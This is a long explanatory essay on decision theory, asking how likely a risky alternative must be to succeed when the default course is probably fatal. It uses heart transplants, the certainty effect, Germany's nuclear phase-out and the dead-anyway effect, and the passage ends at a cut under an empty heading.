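# When the default is probably fatal: how good an uncertain alternative has to be

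## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Decision theory studies how to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. One practical question it addresses is what people should do when their present course will probably end in catastrophe. An alternative might save them, but it may be expensive or dangerous. How likely must it be to succeed before they should choose it?

The surgeon Christiaan Barnard, who performed the first human-to-human heart transplant in Cape Town in December 1967, illustrated the problem with a well-known comparison between a dying patient and a man chased by a lion to the bank of a river full of crocodiles. The man jumps in, convinced that he has a chance of reaching the other side. But, Barnard added, "you would not accept such odds if there were no lion". The remark circulates in slightly different versions. *Christiaan Barnard* (Abrahams, 2014)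 takes its version from an online biography, while the collection *Science Quotes by Christiaan Barnard* takes the wording above from a 2005 nursing ethics textbook by Janie Butts and Karen Rich.

Barnard's first transplant patient was in much the same position as the man on the bank. Louis Washkansky, aged 53, was bedridden with severe heart failure. According to *Christiaan Barnard* (Cooper, 2018), he accepted the transplant readily because he knew he had no alternative if he wanted to stay alive. He died of pneumonia 18 days after the operation.

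Doctors and patients still face this choice over untested treatments for fatal diseases, and climate researchers face a version of it over solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space. The sharpest dispute today is about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, expect it to kill everyone and want humanity to look for other paths.

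### "Will it work?" and "is it better?"

The swimmer's chance of getting past the crocodiles is the same whether or not there is a lion on the bank, yet jumping in is sensible if the lion is there and mad if it isn't. To decide, the man has to ask whether jumping is better than staying, which depends on both the river and the lion, and not just whether the swim will work, which depends only on the river.

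Whether an option will probably work and whether it is the better choice are easy to confuse because the two questions usually have the same answer. The answers differ when the starting position is very bad or very good. An operation that saves 30 patients in 100 will probably not work for any one of them, but it is still the better choice for somebody who has a 5 in 100 chance without it. Somebody who would recover 97 times in 100 without surgery is better off refusing an operation that succeeds 90 times in 100, even though it would probably work.

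Barnard's rules for selecting patients focus on the second question. In a short defence of transplantation, Barnard (1969), in *Opinion*, reported the accepted view that a patient should receive an organ only if the disease of the old one is irreversible, conventional therapy can do no more, and the patient is dying. These conditions all describe the patient's prospects without a transplant and set no minimum chance that the transplant will succeed. On the transplant's chance of success, Barnard cited a World Medical Association recommendation that a doctor must be free to use a new measure which in his judgement offers hope of saving life, restoring health or relieving suffering.

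"Hope" is a low and vague standard. We need numbers to decide how much hope is enough, and what to do about a treatment that offers a little hope but causes a good deal of pain.

### One patient in numbers

Suppose doctors estimate that a patient with a failing heart has a 5 in 100 chance of being alive in a year without a new operation, and a 30 in 100 chance with it. He has two *options*, carrying on as he is or having the operation. For simplicity, there are two *outcomes*, being alive in a year and being dead. Each outcome has a *probability* under each option.

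A *utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing. The scale is arbitrary, so let survival be worth 1 and the catastrophe, here his death, be worth 0. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Carrying on has an expected utility of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05, and the operation has one of 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.30. The operation is therefore the better choice, even though he will most likely die after it.

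The operation is the *alternative*, the uncertain course of action he is considering. Carrying on is the *default*, which is whatever happens if he does not take the alternative. A default can involve action, such as continuing to take pills every morning. The chance of survival is *d* under the default and *a* under the alternative. Here *d* is 0.05 and *a* is 0.30.

The *bar* is the lowest chance of success at which the alternative is worth choosing. If the patient cares only about being alive in a year, the bar is *d*, and any operation that gives him a better than 5 in 100 chance of that is worth choosing. Under the *guarantee standard*, an alternative must be certain or nearly certain to work before anyone pursues it, which puts the bar at or near 100 in 100 regardless of *d*.

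An operation also has a cost, *c*, which includes pain and money. In the simplest case, the patient bears this cost whether or not the operation works. If the operation fails, it may also do extra harm, *h*, such as an earlier or more painful death than he would have had without it. Both *c* and *h* are shares of the value of survival. For example, a cost of 0.02 means that he would accept a chance of survival two percentage points lower to avoid that cost.

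Suppose that *c* is 0.02 and *h* is 0.10. A successful operation is then worth 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. A failed one is worth 0 − 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.12, which is negative because it is worse than dying without surgery. The expected utility of the operation falls to 0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × (−0.12) = 0.21, still about four times the default's 0.05. But the chance of success at which the two options break even rises from 5 in 100 to a little over 15 in 100. An operation with a 10 in 100 chance of success would therefore no longer be worthwhile, even though it doubles the default's chance of survival.

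These calculations assume that *a* and *d* refer to the same outcome over the same period, which is easy to overlook. Barnard told Washkansky and his wife that the transplant had an 80% chance of success, a claim that the ethicists Peter Singer and Helga Kuhse later criticised as unfounded and misleading. Even if the figure had been accurate, it would have meant little without a definition of success. Washkansky woke up and talked to his wife but never went home, so whether his transplant succeeded depends on the definition. If *d* is the chance of being alive in a year, *a* must be the chance of that too, not the chance of surviving the operation.

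Real choices also have more than two possible outcomes. Barnard's second patient, Philip Blaiberg, lived for almost 19 months, and Cooper reports that the fifth lived for almost 13 years and the sixth for more than 23. Expected utility can account for this by giving each length and quality of life its own value between 0 and 1. The two-outcome version is easier to follow and keeps the structure of the choice.

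### When the odds do not matter

Sometimes a person can choose well without any probabilities. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good whatever happens, and better in at least one case. To see whether the operation dominates the default, we can leave *c* and *h* at zero for now and list the four situations the patient could be in.

| | The operation would save him | The operation would not save him |
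|---|---|---|
| **He would die without it** | Operation better | No difference |
| **He would live without it** | No difference | Operation worse |

The bottom right-hand cell keeps surgery from being the dominant choice, because the patient might be one of the 5 in 100 who would have survived without it, and the surgeon might kill him. To weigh that possibility against the top left-hand cell, he needs the probabilities, so he has to use expected utility again.

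If *d* is exactly zero, the bottom row disappears and the table no longer contains anything he might lose. The operation then dominates as long as it has any chance of success. The example of the lion and the crocodiles is persuasive for the same reason. The lion will certainly eat the man if he stays, and being eaten by a crocodile is about as bad as being eaten by a lion, so he can jump without knowing how many crocodiles there are.

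Few real cases are this clear-cut. In 1969 Barnard estimated that his first five transplant patients would have lived 30 days on average without the operation. They had that time to lose, and Washkansky lived only 18 days after his transplant. So even a patient with no chance of surviving the year had a *c* and an *h* above zero. Dominance fails if either is above zero, because the operation makes things worse in the case where he dies both ways. The comparison with the lion is best read as a limiting case that real choices approach, some of them closely.

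Whether a patient chose well depends on how *d*, *a*, *c* and *h* looked to a reasonable person on the day he agreed, not on how things turned out. Neither Washkansky's quick death nor Blaiberg's 19 months of survival shows whether he was right to accept.

### Investigating, trying and relying on an alternative

Arguments about long shots often go wrong because the two sides have different decisions in mind. Someone may be proposing to pay for research into whether an alternative works, to go ahead and try it, or to rely on it and give up everything else. The alternative has to meet a different standard for each, and it can be worth researching but far from good enough to rely on.

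To get an idea of the distances, suppose the patient's alternative is a drug instead of an operation, with *d* still at 0.05, *c* at 0.02 and *h* at 0.10. Nobody knows whether the drug acts on his disease, but the researchers think there is a 10 in 100 chance that it does. If so, it has a 60 in 100 chance of saving him, and otherwise it has none.

Taking the drug untested is a bad idea. It gives him only a 6 in 100 chance of survival overall (a tenth of 60), and its expected utility, including the cost and the extra harm, is about −0.05, compared with 0.05 for the default.

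Now suppose that a laboratory can first test the drug on a sample of his tissue. The test is always right, but it lowers his utility by 0.005. Nine times in ten it shows that the drug is inactive, and he returns to the default, having lost only that 0.005. One time in ten it shows that the drug is active, and he takes it, which is worth 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × (−0.12) = 0.54. Testing first therefore has an expected utility of about 0.09. That is well above the default, even though taking the same drug untested would be worse than the default.

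The bar for taking the test is even lower. Good news would improve his position by 0.49, from 0.05 to 0.54. The test is worth taking if the chance of good news multiplied by 0.49 exceeds the 0.005 he gives up to take it, so that chance must be above about 1 in 100. Economists call the gain from finding out before choosing the *value of information*.

He needs much better odds to rely on the drug than to try it. Suppose the heart operation described earlier is also available, but the drug would leave him too weak for surgery. The drug then has to beat the operation's 0.21, not just the default's 0.05. Since cost and extra harm are the same for both, the drug must match the operation's 30 in 100 chance of saving him, which requires at least a 50 in 100 chance that it acts on his disease.

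| Decision | What the drug has to beat | Lowest chance that it acts on the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate: test it first | The default | About 1 in 100 |
| Try: take it untested, with nothing else on offer | The default | About 26 in 100 |
| Rely on: take it and give up the operation | The operation | 50 in 100 |

The figures depend on the invented numbers, but the reasons for the order apply to other cases. Someone who investigates an option risks little and can stop if the findings are bad. Someone who tries it has to commit everything it requires and suffers any harm it does. Someone who relies on it also gives up whatever the next best option would have given them.

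The gap between the first two bars can narrow or close. Real tests are sometimes wrong, which lowers the value of a favorable result. Some are dangerous, so the investigation has its own *h*. Tests also take time, and a two-month test is useless to a man with 30 days to live.

Sometimes the only way to investigate is to try. Critics of the early transplants complained that the staff and money they used far outweighed the results, and that other medical services needed both more urgently. Barnard answered that open-heart surgery had met the same criticism in its first years, before experience made the methods simpler and more widely usable. His argument relies on the value of information, because it counts what later patients stand to gain from the earlier operations. Barnard's fifth and sixth patients did live far longer than his first four, though six people are too few to show that experience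 made the difference. Those gains may be a good reason for a hospital to run a transplant programme, but they are no reason for a patient to have the operation, which must be worth the risk for him.

The difference between investigating a plan and relying on it matters just as much when more than one life is at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether human intelligence augmentation, making people markedly more intelligent by biological or technical means, would work out as a plan. They still call for much more investment in it and exploration of it, and they advise humanity against relying on any single plan. If augmentation will probably fail, that is a good reason not to rely on it. Someone who wants to stop the research would also have to show that the chance of success is too small to justify even investigating it, or that the research does harm.

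## Why a guarantee is the wrong requirement

The patient with the failing heart has a 5 in 100 chance of surviving the year if he carries on as he is. Under a guarantee standard, he would refuse any operation that the surgeon cannot promise will work. That is bad advice for him, though it would be good advice for a healthy man. To explain why, we need to work out how good an alternative has to be for any given default.

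### How the bar depends on the default

In the simplest case, the person pays the cost *c* whatever happens, and a failed attempt does no extra harm, so *h* is zero. If the alternative works, he survives and has paid the cost, which is worth 1 − *c*. If it fails, he has paid the cost and dies anyway, which is worth −*c*. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the alternative's expected utility:

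*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)(−*c*) = *a* − *ac* − *c* + *ac* = *a* − *c*

The default is worth *d*. The alternative is therefore the better choice when *a* − *c* is greater than *d*, or

*a* > *d* + *c*

The alternative only has to beat the default by enough to outweigh its downsides. With *c* at 0.02, the threshold is as follows.

| Chance of survival under the default (*d*) | Bar (*d* + *c*) | Highest chance of failure a worthwhile alternative can have |
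|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 3 in 100 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 48 in 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 93 in 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 97 in 100 |

The cost adds the same two points to the required chance of success in every row, and the default accounts for the rest. An alternative with an even chance of working falls far short for someone whose default is 0.95, falls just short for someone at 0.50, and is several times better than it needs to be for the patient at 0.05.

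An alternative that is certain to work has an *a* of 1, so demanding certainty is right only if *d* + *c* is close to 1. When the cost is small, this requires the default to be nearly safe. The sum can also approach 1 if the cost is enormous, but then the person would have to regard going through with the alternative as nearly as bad as dying. A failure that is worse than the default raises the required *a*, and a cost that matters only to survivors raises it by less than the formula suggests. Later sections cover both complications.

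A guarantee is not always enough. A patient who values survival at 1 and death at 0, and has a 99 in 100 chance of surviving without an operation, should turn down one that is certain to work if its drawbacks reduce its value to him by 0.02. The operation is then worth 0.98 to him, and going without it is worth 0.99.

The friend's advice does a lot of harm when the default is bad. Suppose a thousand patients are in the same position, and the operation has a 30 in 100 chance of success. If they all refuse it because the surgeon can't promise success, about 50 will be alive in a year, compared with about 300 if they all accept. The patients themselves count the pain and expense of a thousand operations as equivalent to losing 20 lives, so refusing leaves the group worse off by the equivalent of about 230 lives.

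### The false premise

Someone who asks for a guarantee is usually relying on an argument like this one:

1. The alternative might fail, and failure would be a catastrophe.
2. Nobody should choose an option that might end in catastrophe when a safe option is available.
3. Carrying on with the default is a safe option.
4. Therefore, nobody should choose the alternative.

The argument is valid, but its premise that carrying on is safe is false whenever the default is probably fatal. The other premises are reasonable, since nearly every real alternative might fail and it is sensible to prefer a safe option if that doesn't mean giving up too much. People seldom state the false premise, which helps the argument sound better than it is. Without that premise, the rule about avoiding catastrophe doesn't support the default, which is more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe.

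A defender of the guarantee standard could concede this and argue that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, as many surgeons would feel if a patient died on the operating table. That is a reason to set *h* above zero, which raises the bar, but the defender has to say by how much. Raising the patient's bar from 7 in 100 to 97 in 100 would require an *h* of about 30, which means counting the harm of causing his death about 30 times as much as the life the operation might save.

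A more practical defence is that people oversell the alternatives they propose. Barnard, for example, claimed that Washkansky's transplant had an 80% chance of success. But overselling is an error in *a*, and using a lower *a* corrects it. A patient who halves every figure a surgeon gives him will still accept an operation advertised at 30 in 100, since 15 is well above 7. If he insisted on 100 instead, he would turn away honest surgeons as well as boastful ones.

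Harold Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, criticised a closely related mistake, which he called the "nirvana" approach to public policy. Economists who take this approach compare an existing, imperfect institution with an ideal one, and Demsetz wanted them to compare real institutions with each other. As Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* explains, he was criticising fellow economist Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets invest too little in research and invention. Demsetz replied that a market's falling short of an ideal is no evidence that a government would do better, because governments fall short too.

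Asking for a guarantee reverses this mistake. The economists Demsetz had in mind measured the existing arrangement against perfection and concluded that something else must be better, without looking at the alternative. Someone who asks for a guarantee expects perfection of the alternative instead, and concludes that the existing arrangement must be better without looking at it.

Demsetz's criticism also applies to anyone who is too keen on an alternative. He listed three fallacies to which the nirvana approach is prone, and the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes his names for them: "the grass is always greener", "the free lunch" and "the people could be different". A patient who reasons that any operation must be better than dying commits the first fallacy. If his default chance of survival is 5 in 100, an operation doesn't have to be very promising to be worth choosing,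 but one with a 4 in 100 chance of success is still a bad choice, even if it is free.

### Why people ask for guarantees anyway

One explanation for the appeal of guarantees is that people give certain outcomes more weight than expected utility allows. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the *certainty effect* in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked 95 people to make two hypothetical choices between a smaller and a larger prize. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, and the smaller was about a typical family's monthly income.

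| | Prize of 3,000 | Prize of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **One prize is certain** | 100 in 100 chance: 80% chose it | 80 in 100 chance: 20% chose it |
| **Neither prize is certain** | 25 in 100 chance: 35% chose it | 20 in 100 chance: 65% chose it |

Every chance in the bottom row is a quarter of the chance above it, and the two choices are otherwise the same. This should make no difference to anyone who maximises expected utility. Such a person prefers the certain 3,000 only if they value it at more than 0.80 times the value of 4,000. They prefer a 20 in 100 chance of 4,000 to a 25 in 100 chance of 3,000 only if they value 3,000 at less than 0.20/0.25, or 0.80, times the value of 4,000. No one can meet both conditions, yet most people chose 3,000 when it was certain and 4,000 when neither prize was certain.

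Kahneman and Tversky found the same reversal with holidays. When people chose between a certain week in England and a 50% chance of three weeks in England, France and Italy, 78% took the week in England. When the chances were cut to 10% for the week and 5% for the longer tour, 67% preferred the tour.

Insurance is an example closer to the guarantee standard. In *Probabilistic Insurance*, Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) studied a policy with a small chance that the insurer will not pay a valid claim. If that chance is 1%, the policy is worth about 99% as much as one that always pays, so a discount of about 1% should be enough, but people surveyed wanted more than 20% off.

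Researchers still disagree about how common the certainty effect is. People sometimes choose carelessly, and cutting both chances to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility between the options to a quarter. The same amount of carelessness then pushes the results closer to an even split, which can look like a certainty effect where none exists. Christina McGranaghan and colleagues raised this problem in 2024, and found no systematic effect when they asked people to put a value on gambles instead of choosing between them.

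In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that valuations are biased too. They propose a stricter test of paired choices, which counts an effect only if the majority changes sides. Carelessness can shrink a majority, but in the models they consider it does not turn one into a minority. Of 143 earlier studies, 41% pass this test and 7% show the opposite effect. The results Kahneman and Tversky reported for the two prizes also pass, since support for the smaller prize fell from 80% to 35%. But in the data from McGranaghan's team, the effect and its opposite are equally common, at 10% each. Echenique and Tserenjigmid think the results differ because earlier researchers mostly used prizes and probabilities from the range where the effect shows up. The effect therefore seems real, but it depends a good deal on the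 prizes and probabilities people are offered.

The certainty effect also reverses when people choose between losses. When Kahneman and Tversky turned the prizes into losses, 92% of people preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. So someone who sees the default as a certain loss should be inclined to gamble, perhaps too readily. The certainty effect can explain a demand for guarantees only from people who expect to keep what they have if they do nothing, and these are the same people who would accept the false premise that carrying on is safe.

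Vagueness may also count against untested alternatives. Kahneman and Tversky cite earlier work implying that people give less weight to a chance when it is vague, and the chance that an untried treatment will work is usually vaguer than the death rate of the disease.

Some people may value certainty for the peace of mind it brings, which is legitimate and should be counted in the utilities. But a man who has a 5 in 100 chance of surviving the year without an operation will not get peace of mind by refusing it.

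### The charge of a double standard

People who oppose a dangerous technology often support an alternative that will probably fail. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, oppose building superintelligence but support human intelligence augmentation, which they admit is very uncertain. Their opponents might complain that they demand near-certainty from other people's plans but accept a low chance of success from their own.

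The same rule can lead to different safety requirements. Regulators accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would not allow in a vaccine for healthy children, because the cancer patients are in far more danger without the drug than the children are without the vaccine.

The same reasoning applies to technologies. Suppose humanity has a 95 in 100 chance of getting through the next few decades if nobody builds a certain machine, a 5 in 100 chance if its makers go ahead as planned, and *c* is 0.02. Someone deciding whether humanity should build the machine at all compares it with a default of 0.95, so it must be at least 97 in 100 safe. Someone looking for an alternative while the makers press ahead compares that alternative with a default of 0.05, so a chance of 7 in 100 is enough. Both are testing whether *a* is greater than *d* + *c*.

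The charge is fair if a critic changes the default to suit the argument. If humanity can decline to build the machine, declining gives it a 95 in 100 chance of surviving, and the critic's own plan has to beat that. If somebody will build the machine regardless, a company deciding whether to build a safer version also faces a bad default, and the company's plan should have to clear only the same low bar as the critic's. Anyone who makes a comparison like this has to say who is deciding and what will happen if they refrain.

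Bostrom and his critics may also disagree about how safe the default is, even if they apply the same standard. His comparison with risky surgery implies that life without superintelligence is far from safe. If he is right, the threshold for building it is lower than 97 in 100.

### When near-certainty is a fair demand

Demanding near-certainty is most clearly reasonable when the default is safe. A passenger can stay at home, so she is right to expect an aircraft to be almost certain to arrive. The same goes for a healthy person considering cosmetic surgery.

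Near-certainty can also be a fair demand when the default is bad, if the step is irreversible and waiting carries little risk. Irreversibility alone is not enough, because for the man on the riverbank, being eaten by the lion is as irreversible as jumping. He also needs to know whether he could learn anything useful before jumping, and how much he would risk by waiting.

Suppose that somebody can wait and find out for certain whether an alternative works, and that waiting costs *w*, again as a share of the value of survival. If he commits himself now and the alternative turns out to be useless, he has thrown away his chance under the default, *d*, and paid *c* for nothing. Waiting would have saved him both. The probability that the alternative is useless is 1 − *a*, so waiting is better as long as (1 − *a*)(*d* + *c*) is greater than *w*. He should commit himself now only if

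*a* > 1 − *w*/(*d* + *c*)

and, as before, only if *a* is also greater than *d* + *c*. With *c* at 0.02 and *w* at 0.01, the bars are much higher than they were.

| *d* | Bar if it is now or never | Bar for committing now if he can wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

Someone with an even chance of survival should therefore insist on near-certainty before taking an irreversible step, if a short delay that would do little harm could settle the question. Even the patient with a 0.05 chance of survival should require a probability of 0.86. These thresholds apply to committing today, not to deciding whether to run the test.

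The higher bars fall if waiting does more harm or if the test is unreliable. For the patient at 0.05, the bar is back down to about 7 in 100 once he loses 0.065 by waiting. So a person who demands near-certainty on these grounds should be able to say what the delay will reveal and why the catastrophe will not happen first.

### Germany's reactors and what replaced them

Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations is a rare case where a comparison of this kind can use measured numbers. It shows how much can depend on what would replace a risky option. It cannot show what people should do when they face probable death, because the default was not fatal.

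Before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany's 17 reactors produced about a quarter of its electricity. The government took eight of them offline within days of the accident, and in May it decided to keep those eight closed and shut the rest by 2022. Nobody could guarantee that a German reactor would never have a serious accident. If we treat keeping the reactors as the alternative, the default is whatever supplied the electricity after they closed.

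Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, set out to measure that default. Coal became cheaper and wind and solar power grew during the phase-out, so comparing the years before and after 2011 would not have isolated its effect. The economists therefore trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017. The model predicts each power plant's output from electricity demand, the weather, the plant's running costs and the availability of other plants. To include imports, they treated each border connection as a plant.

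They then ran the model twice for 2010 to 2017. One run included the closures as they happened, and the other assumed that the ten reactors that closed in that period had kept running at 80% capacity. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the closures. When the economists tested the model on records they had held back from training, it explained 61% of the variation in the plants' hourly output and 93% in their annual output.

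According to these estimates, the closures cut nuclear output by 53.2 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of those, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. The economists used each plant's emission rates to convert the extra output into sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles, and they took the health damage from earlier studies of large European coal plants. They estimated more than 1,100 additional deaths a year.

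The exact number of deaths is uncertain. As a check, Jarvis and colleagues also estimated deaths using data from air pollution monitors near the plants, and got a number about half as large. They prefer the higher figure because it covers more pollutants and better accounts for how pollution spreads, whereas the check counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. Both methods show a substantial number of deaths.

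The economists put the total cost, including climate damage and more expensive electricity, at about $12 billion a year. They estimated the benefit, a lower risk of accidents and less waste to store, at $0.2 billion. In a later peer-reviewed version with the same title (Jarvis et al., 2022), they put the cost at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Most of it still comes from deaths caused by air pollution.

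One could object that an average is little help in judging a rare disaster, so Jarvis and colleagues calculate how likely a disaster would have to be to justify the closures. They assume that the reactors would otherwise have closed ten years later, so the policy reduces the risk for 21 years from 2011. At $12 billion a year, that costs about $250 billion. The highest estimate of the cost of Fukushima is about $750 billion. The closures therefore pay for themselves only if the chance of an accident on that scale in Germany during those 21 years was at least 250/750, or 1 in 3.

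For comparison, Spencer Wheatley and colleagues estimated in 2017 that there is a 50% chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors. If its risk was proportional to that share, the chance of such an accident there over 21 years was only about 1 in 100, even using the 60-year figure.

The lower costs in the published version make the comparison closer. At €3 billion a year, the chance at which the closures break even falls to roughly 1 in 10. A defender of the policy could add that an accident near a large German city might cost far more than Fukushima did. If it cost ten times as much, the closures would break even at about 1 in 100. A case for the closures can therefore be made, but only by combining the lowest estimate of their cost, a high estimate of the frequency of accidents and an accident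 much worse than Fukushima.

Even so, 81% of German residents favoured the policy in a 2015 survey. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022) suggests that this is partly because a nuclear accident is easy to picture, while a death from air pollution is hard to trace to any particular power plant. The certainty effect may also have contributed, though the study did not test for it. Closing a reactor eliminates the risk of an accident there, whereas keeping it open only reduces the much larger number of deaths from coal.

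The other main objection is that some of the wind and solar power built since the government decided to close the reactors might not exist without the closures, because the government raised its renewable energy target after that decision. Jarvis and colleagues tested this by assuming that the closures led to an extra 30 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year by the end of the period. This reduced the estimated cost of the policy only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion a year. The estimated cost of air pollution fell from $8.7 billion to $7.6 billion a year, equivalent to a fall from 1,100 deaths a year to about 960.

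Fossil fuels supplied 46.92% of Germany's electricity in 2023, the year it closed its last reactors. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint by Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), estimates that fossil fuels would have supplied 26.6% that year without the closures.

Opponents of nuclear power can reasonably reply that coal caused these deaths and that Germany should have closed its coal plants too. That reply answers the study if the government could have replaced the reactors with clean power in 2011, because the reactors should then have to beat clean power. If it couldn't, clean power was the kind of ideal Demsetz warned against, and the reactors only had to be safer than coal.

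## What costs count for if you would probably die anyway

Using *d* + *c* as the bar assumes that a cost is equally bad whether or not the person survives. Pain before an operation is equally bad either way, but losing money often isn't. Suppose the patient with the failing heart has no family and has to sell his house to pay for the operation. He will miss the house only if he lives, so the more likely he is to die, the less he loses on average by selling it.

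Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, named this the *dead-anyway effect*. They were studying *willingness to pay*, the most a person would pay for a particular reduction in risk. If money is worth more to him alive than dead, he should pay more for the same small reduction when he is already in greater danger. They point out that someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend nearly everything he has on a small chance of a cure. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, trace the idea back at least to a 1974 article by the economist Michael Jones-Lee.

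### How much a person would pay

Let *p* be a person's risk of death and *w* his wealth. The utility of being alive with that wealth is *u*(*w*), and the utility of dying and leaving it behind is *v*(*w*). His expected utility is (1 − *p*)*u*(*w*) + *p*·*v*(*w*).

Now suppose he can pay *m* to cut the risk by a small amount, *r*. The cut moves a probability of *r* from death to life, which adds *r*[*u*(*w*) − *v*(*w*)] to his expected utility. The payment makes him poorer in both outcomes. Each dollar he gives up costs him *u*′(*w*) if he lives and *v*′(*w*) if he dies. These are the *marginal utilities* of wealth, the amounts that one more dollar would add. He doesn't know which outcome he will get, so a dollar costs him (1 − *p*)*u*′(*w*) + *p*·*v*′(*w*) on average. The most he should pay is the sum at which the gain equals the loss:

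*m*/*r* = [*u*(*w*) − *v*(*w*)] / [(1 − *p*)*u*′(*w*) + *p*·*v*′(*w*)]

The numerator is how much better it is for him to live than to die, and it doesn't depend on *p*. The denominator is the expected value of a dollar to him, which gives more weight to *v*′ and less to *u*′ as *p* rises. If a dollar is worth less to him dead than alive, a higher *p* shrinks the denominator and increases the amount he should pay.

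If wealth is worthless after death, *v*′ is zero and the amount a person should pay for a small cut in risk grows as 1/(1 − *p*). Someone with a 50% risk of death should pay twice as much for the same cut as someone in almost no danger. At 90% he should pay ten times as much, and at 99% a hundred times as much. He should pay more because he is less likely to live to use the money, not because he values his life more than others value theirs.

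The formula only works for small cuts in risk. A person who pays a lot has less left, so each remaining dollar matters more to him, which Pratt and Zeckhauser call the *high-payment effect*. With their illustrative utility functions, a man who has 50 and is certain to die otherwise would pay about 42 for a 1 in 10 chance of survival. A hundred people with the same wealth, each cutting a 1 in 100 risk by a tenth, would pay only about 26 between them, although they save the same number of lives on average. If the man's chance rises to 1 in 4 and the hundred people each cut their risk by a quarter, however, he would pay about 48, which is nearly all he has, and they would pay about 64 between them.

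### The Russian roulette puzzle

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky discussed how much a person forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver should pay to remove one bullet when the gun holds four, and how much when it holds only one. Removing a bullet lowers his risk of death by 1 in 6 either way. Most people feel that removing the only bullet is worth more, because it makes them safe.

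Pratt and Zeckhauser say he should pay more to remove one of the four bullets. With three left, he still has an even chance of dying, and the money would be of no use to him if he died.

Suppose he values nothing after death and his utility while alive is simply his wealth, *w*. With four bullets in the gun, he survives 2 times in 6, so his expected utility is *w*/3. If he pays *m* to remove one, he survives 3 times in 6 and has *w* − *m* left, so his expected utility is (*w* − *m*)/2. The two are equal when *m* is a third of his wealth, so he should pay at most that much. With one bullet, his expected utility is 5*w*/6. If he pays *m* to remove it, he is certain to survive with *w* − *m*, so he should pay at most a sixth of his wealth.

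| Bullets before and after | Most he should pay, as a share of his wealth |
|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | All of it |
| 5 to 4 | 1/2 |
| 4 to 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 to 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 to 1 | 1/5 |
| 1 to 0 | 1/6 |

The exact shares depend on the assumption that utility rises in proportion to wealth, but who should pay more does not. If death is worth 0, the person facing four bullets should pay up to the point where life with his remaining money is worth two-thirds as much as life with all of it. For the person facing one bullet, the limit is five-sixths. As long as more money is better than less, the person facing four bullets should therefore pay more.

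The Big Questions' *Another Rationality Test* (2011), a blog post, makes the argument without algebra. It compares removing both bullets from a six-chamber gun with two bullets to removing one bullet from a six-chamber gun with four. The gun with two bullets is as dangerous as a three-chamber gun with one, so emptying either is worth the same. In the next step, the player's captors toss a coin. On heads they execute him at once, and on tails he plays with the three-chamber gun. The coin shouldn't change what he would pay to empty that gun, because the money is of no use to him if the coin lands heads. But the coin and the three-chamber gun together are equivalent to a six-chamber gun with four bullets, three of which he can't remove. So removing one bullet out of four is worth as much as removing two out of two, which is surely worth more than removing one out of one.

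A person could reject the conclusion if he valued certainty for its own sake, as the certainty effect suggests many people do. But in this game he would feel safe only for a moment before he pulled the trigger, which doesn't seem worth paying much for.

### A lower bar

The same reasoning changes how good an alternative has to be. Suppose that its cost matters only to survivors and that failure does no extra harm. If it works, the outcome is worth 1 − *c*. If it fails, the outcome is worth 0, the same as dying under the default. The alternative's expected utility is therefore *a*(1 − *c*), and it beats the default when

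*a* > *d*/(1 − *c*)

A patient has a 0.01 chance of surviving by default, and he is considering an operation so expensive that surviving with it would be worth only half as much to him as surviving without the expense. Here *c* is 0.5 and the bar is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If the cost counted in every outcome, the bar would be 0.51. An operation with a 5 in 100 chance of success is therefore worth buying if the cost counts only when he survives, but far from worth buying if it counts in every outcome.

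| *d*, with *c* at 0.5 | Bar if the cost matters only to survivors | Bar if it counts in every outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The gap between the two bars narrows as the default gets safer, because it equals *c* multiplied by the chance that an alternative exactly at the lower bar will fail. In the top row, the gap is 0.5 × 0.98, or 0.49.

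The discount depends on how likely the person is to die after paying the cost, not on how likely he is to die under the default. Porat and Tabbach (2010) stress this point in *Risk of Death* and note that the discount vanishes if the precaution eliminates the risk. A dying patient who buys a certain cure will live to feel the full loss of the money he spent. The discount is largest when the precaution is unlikely to save him.

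### Costs that do not shrink

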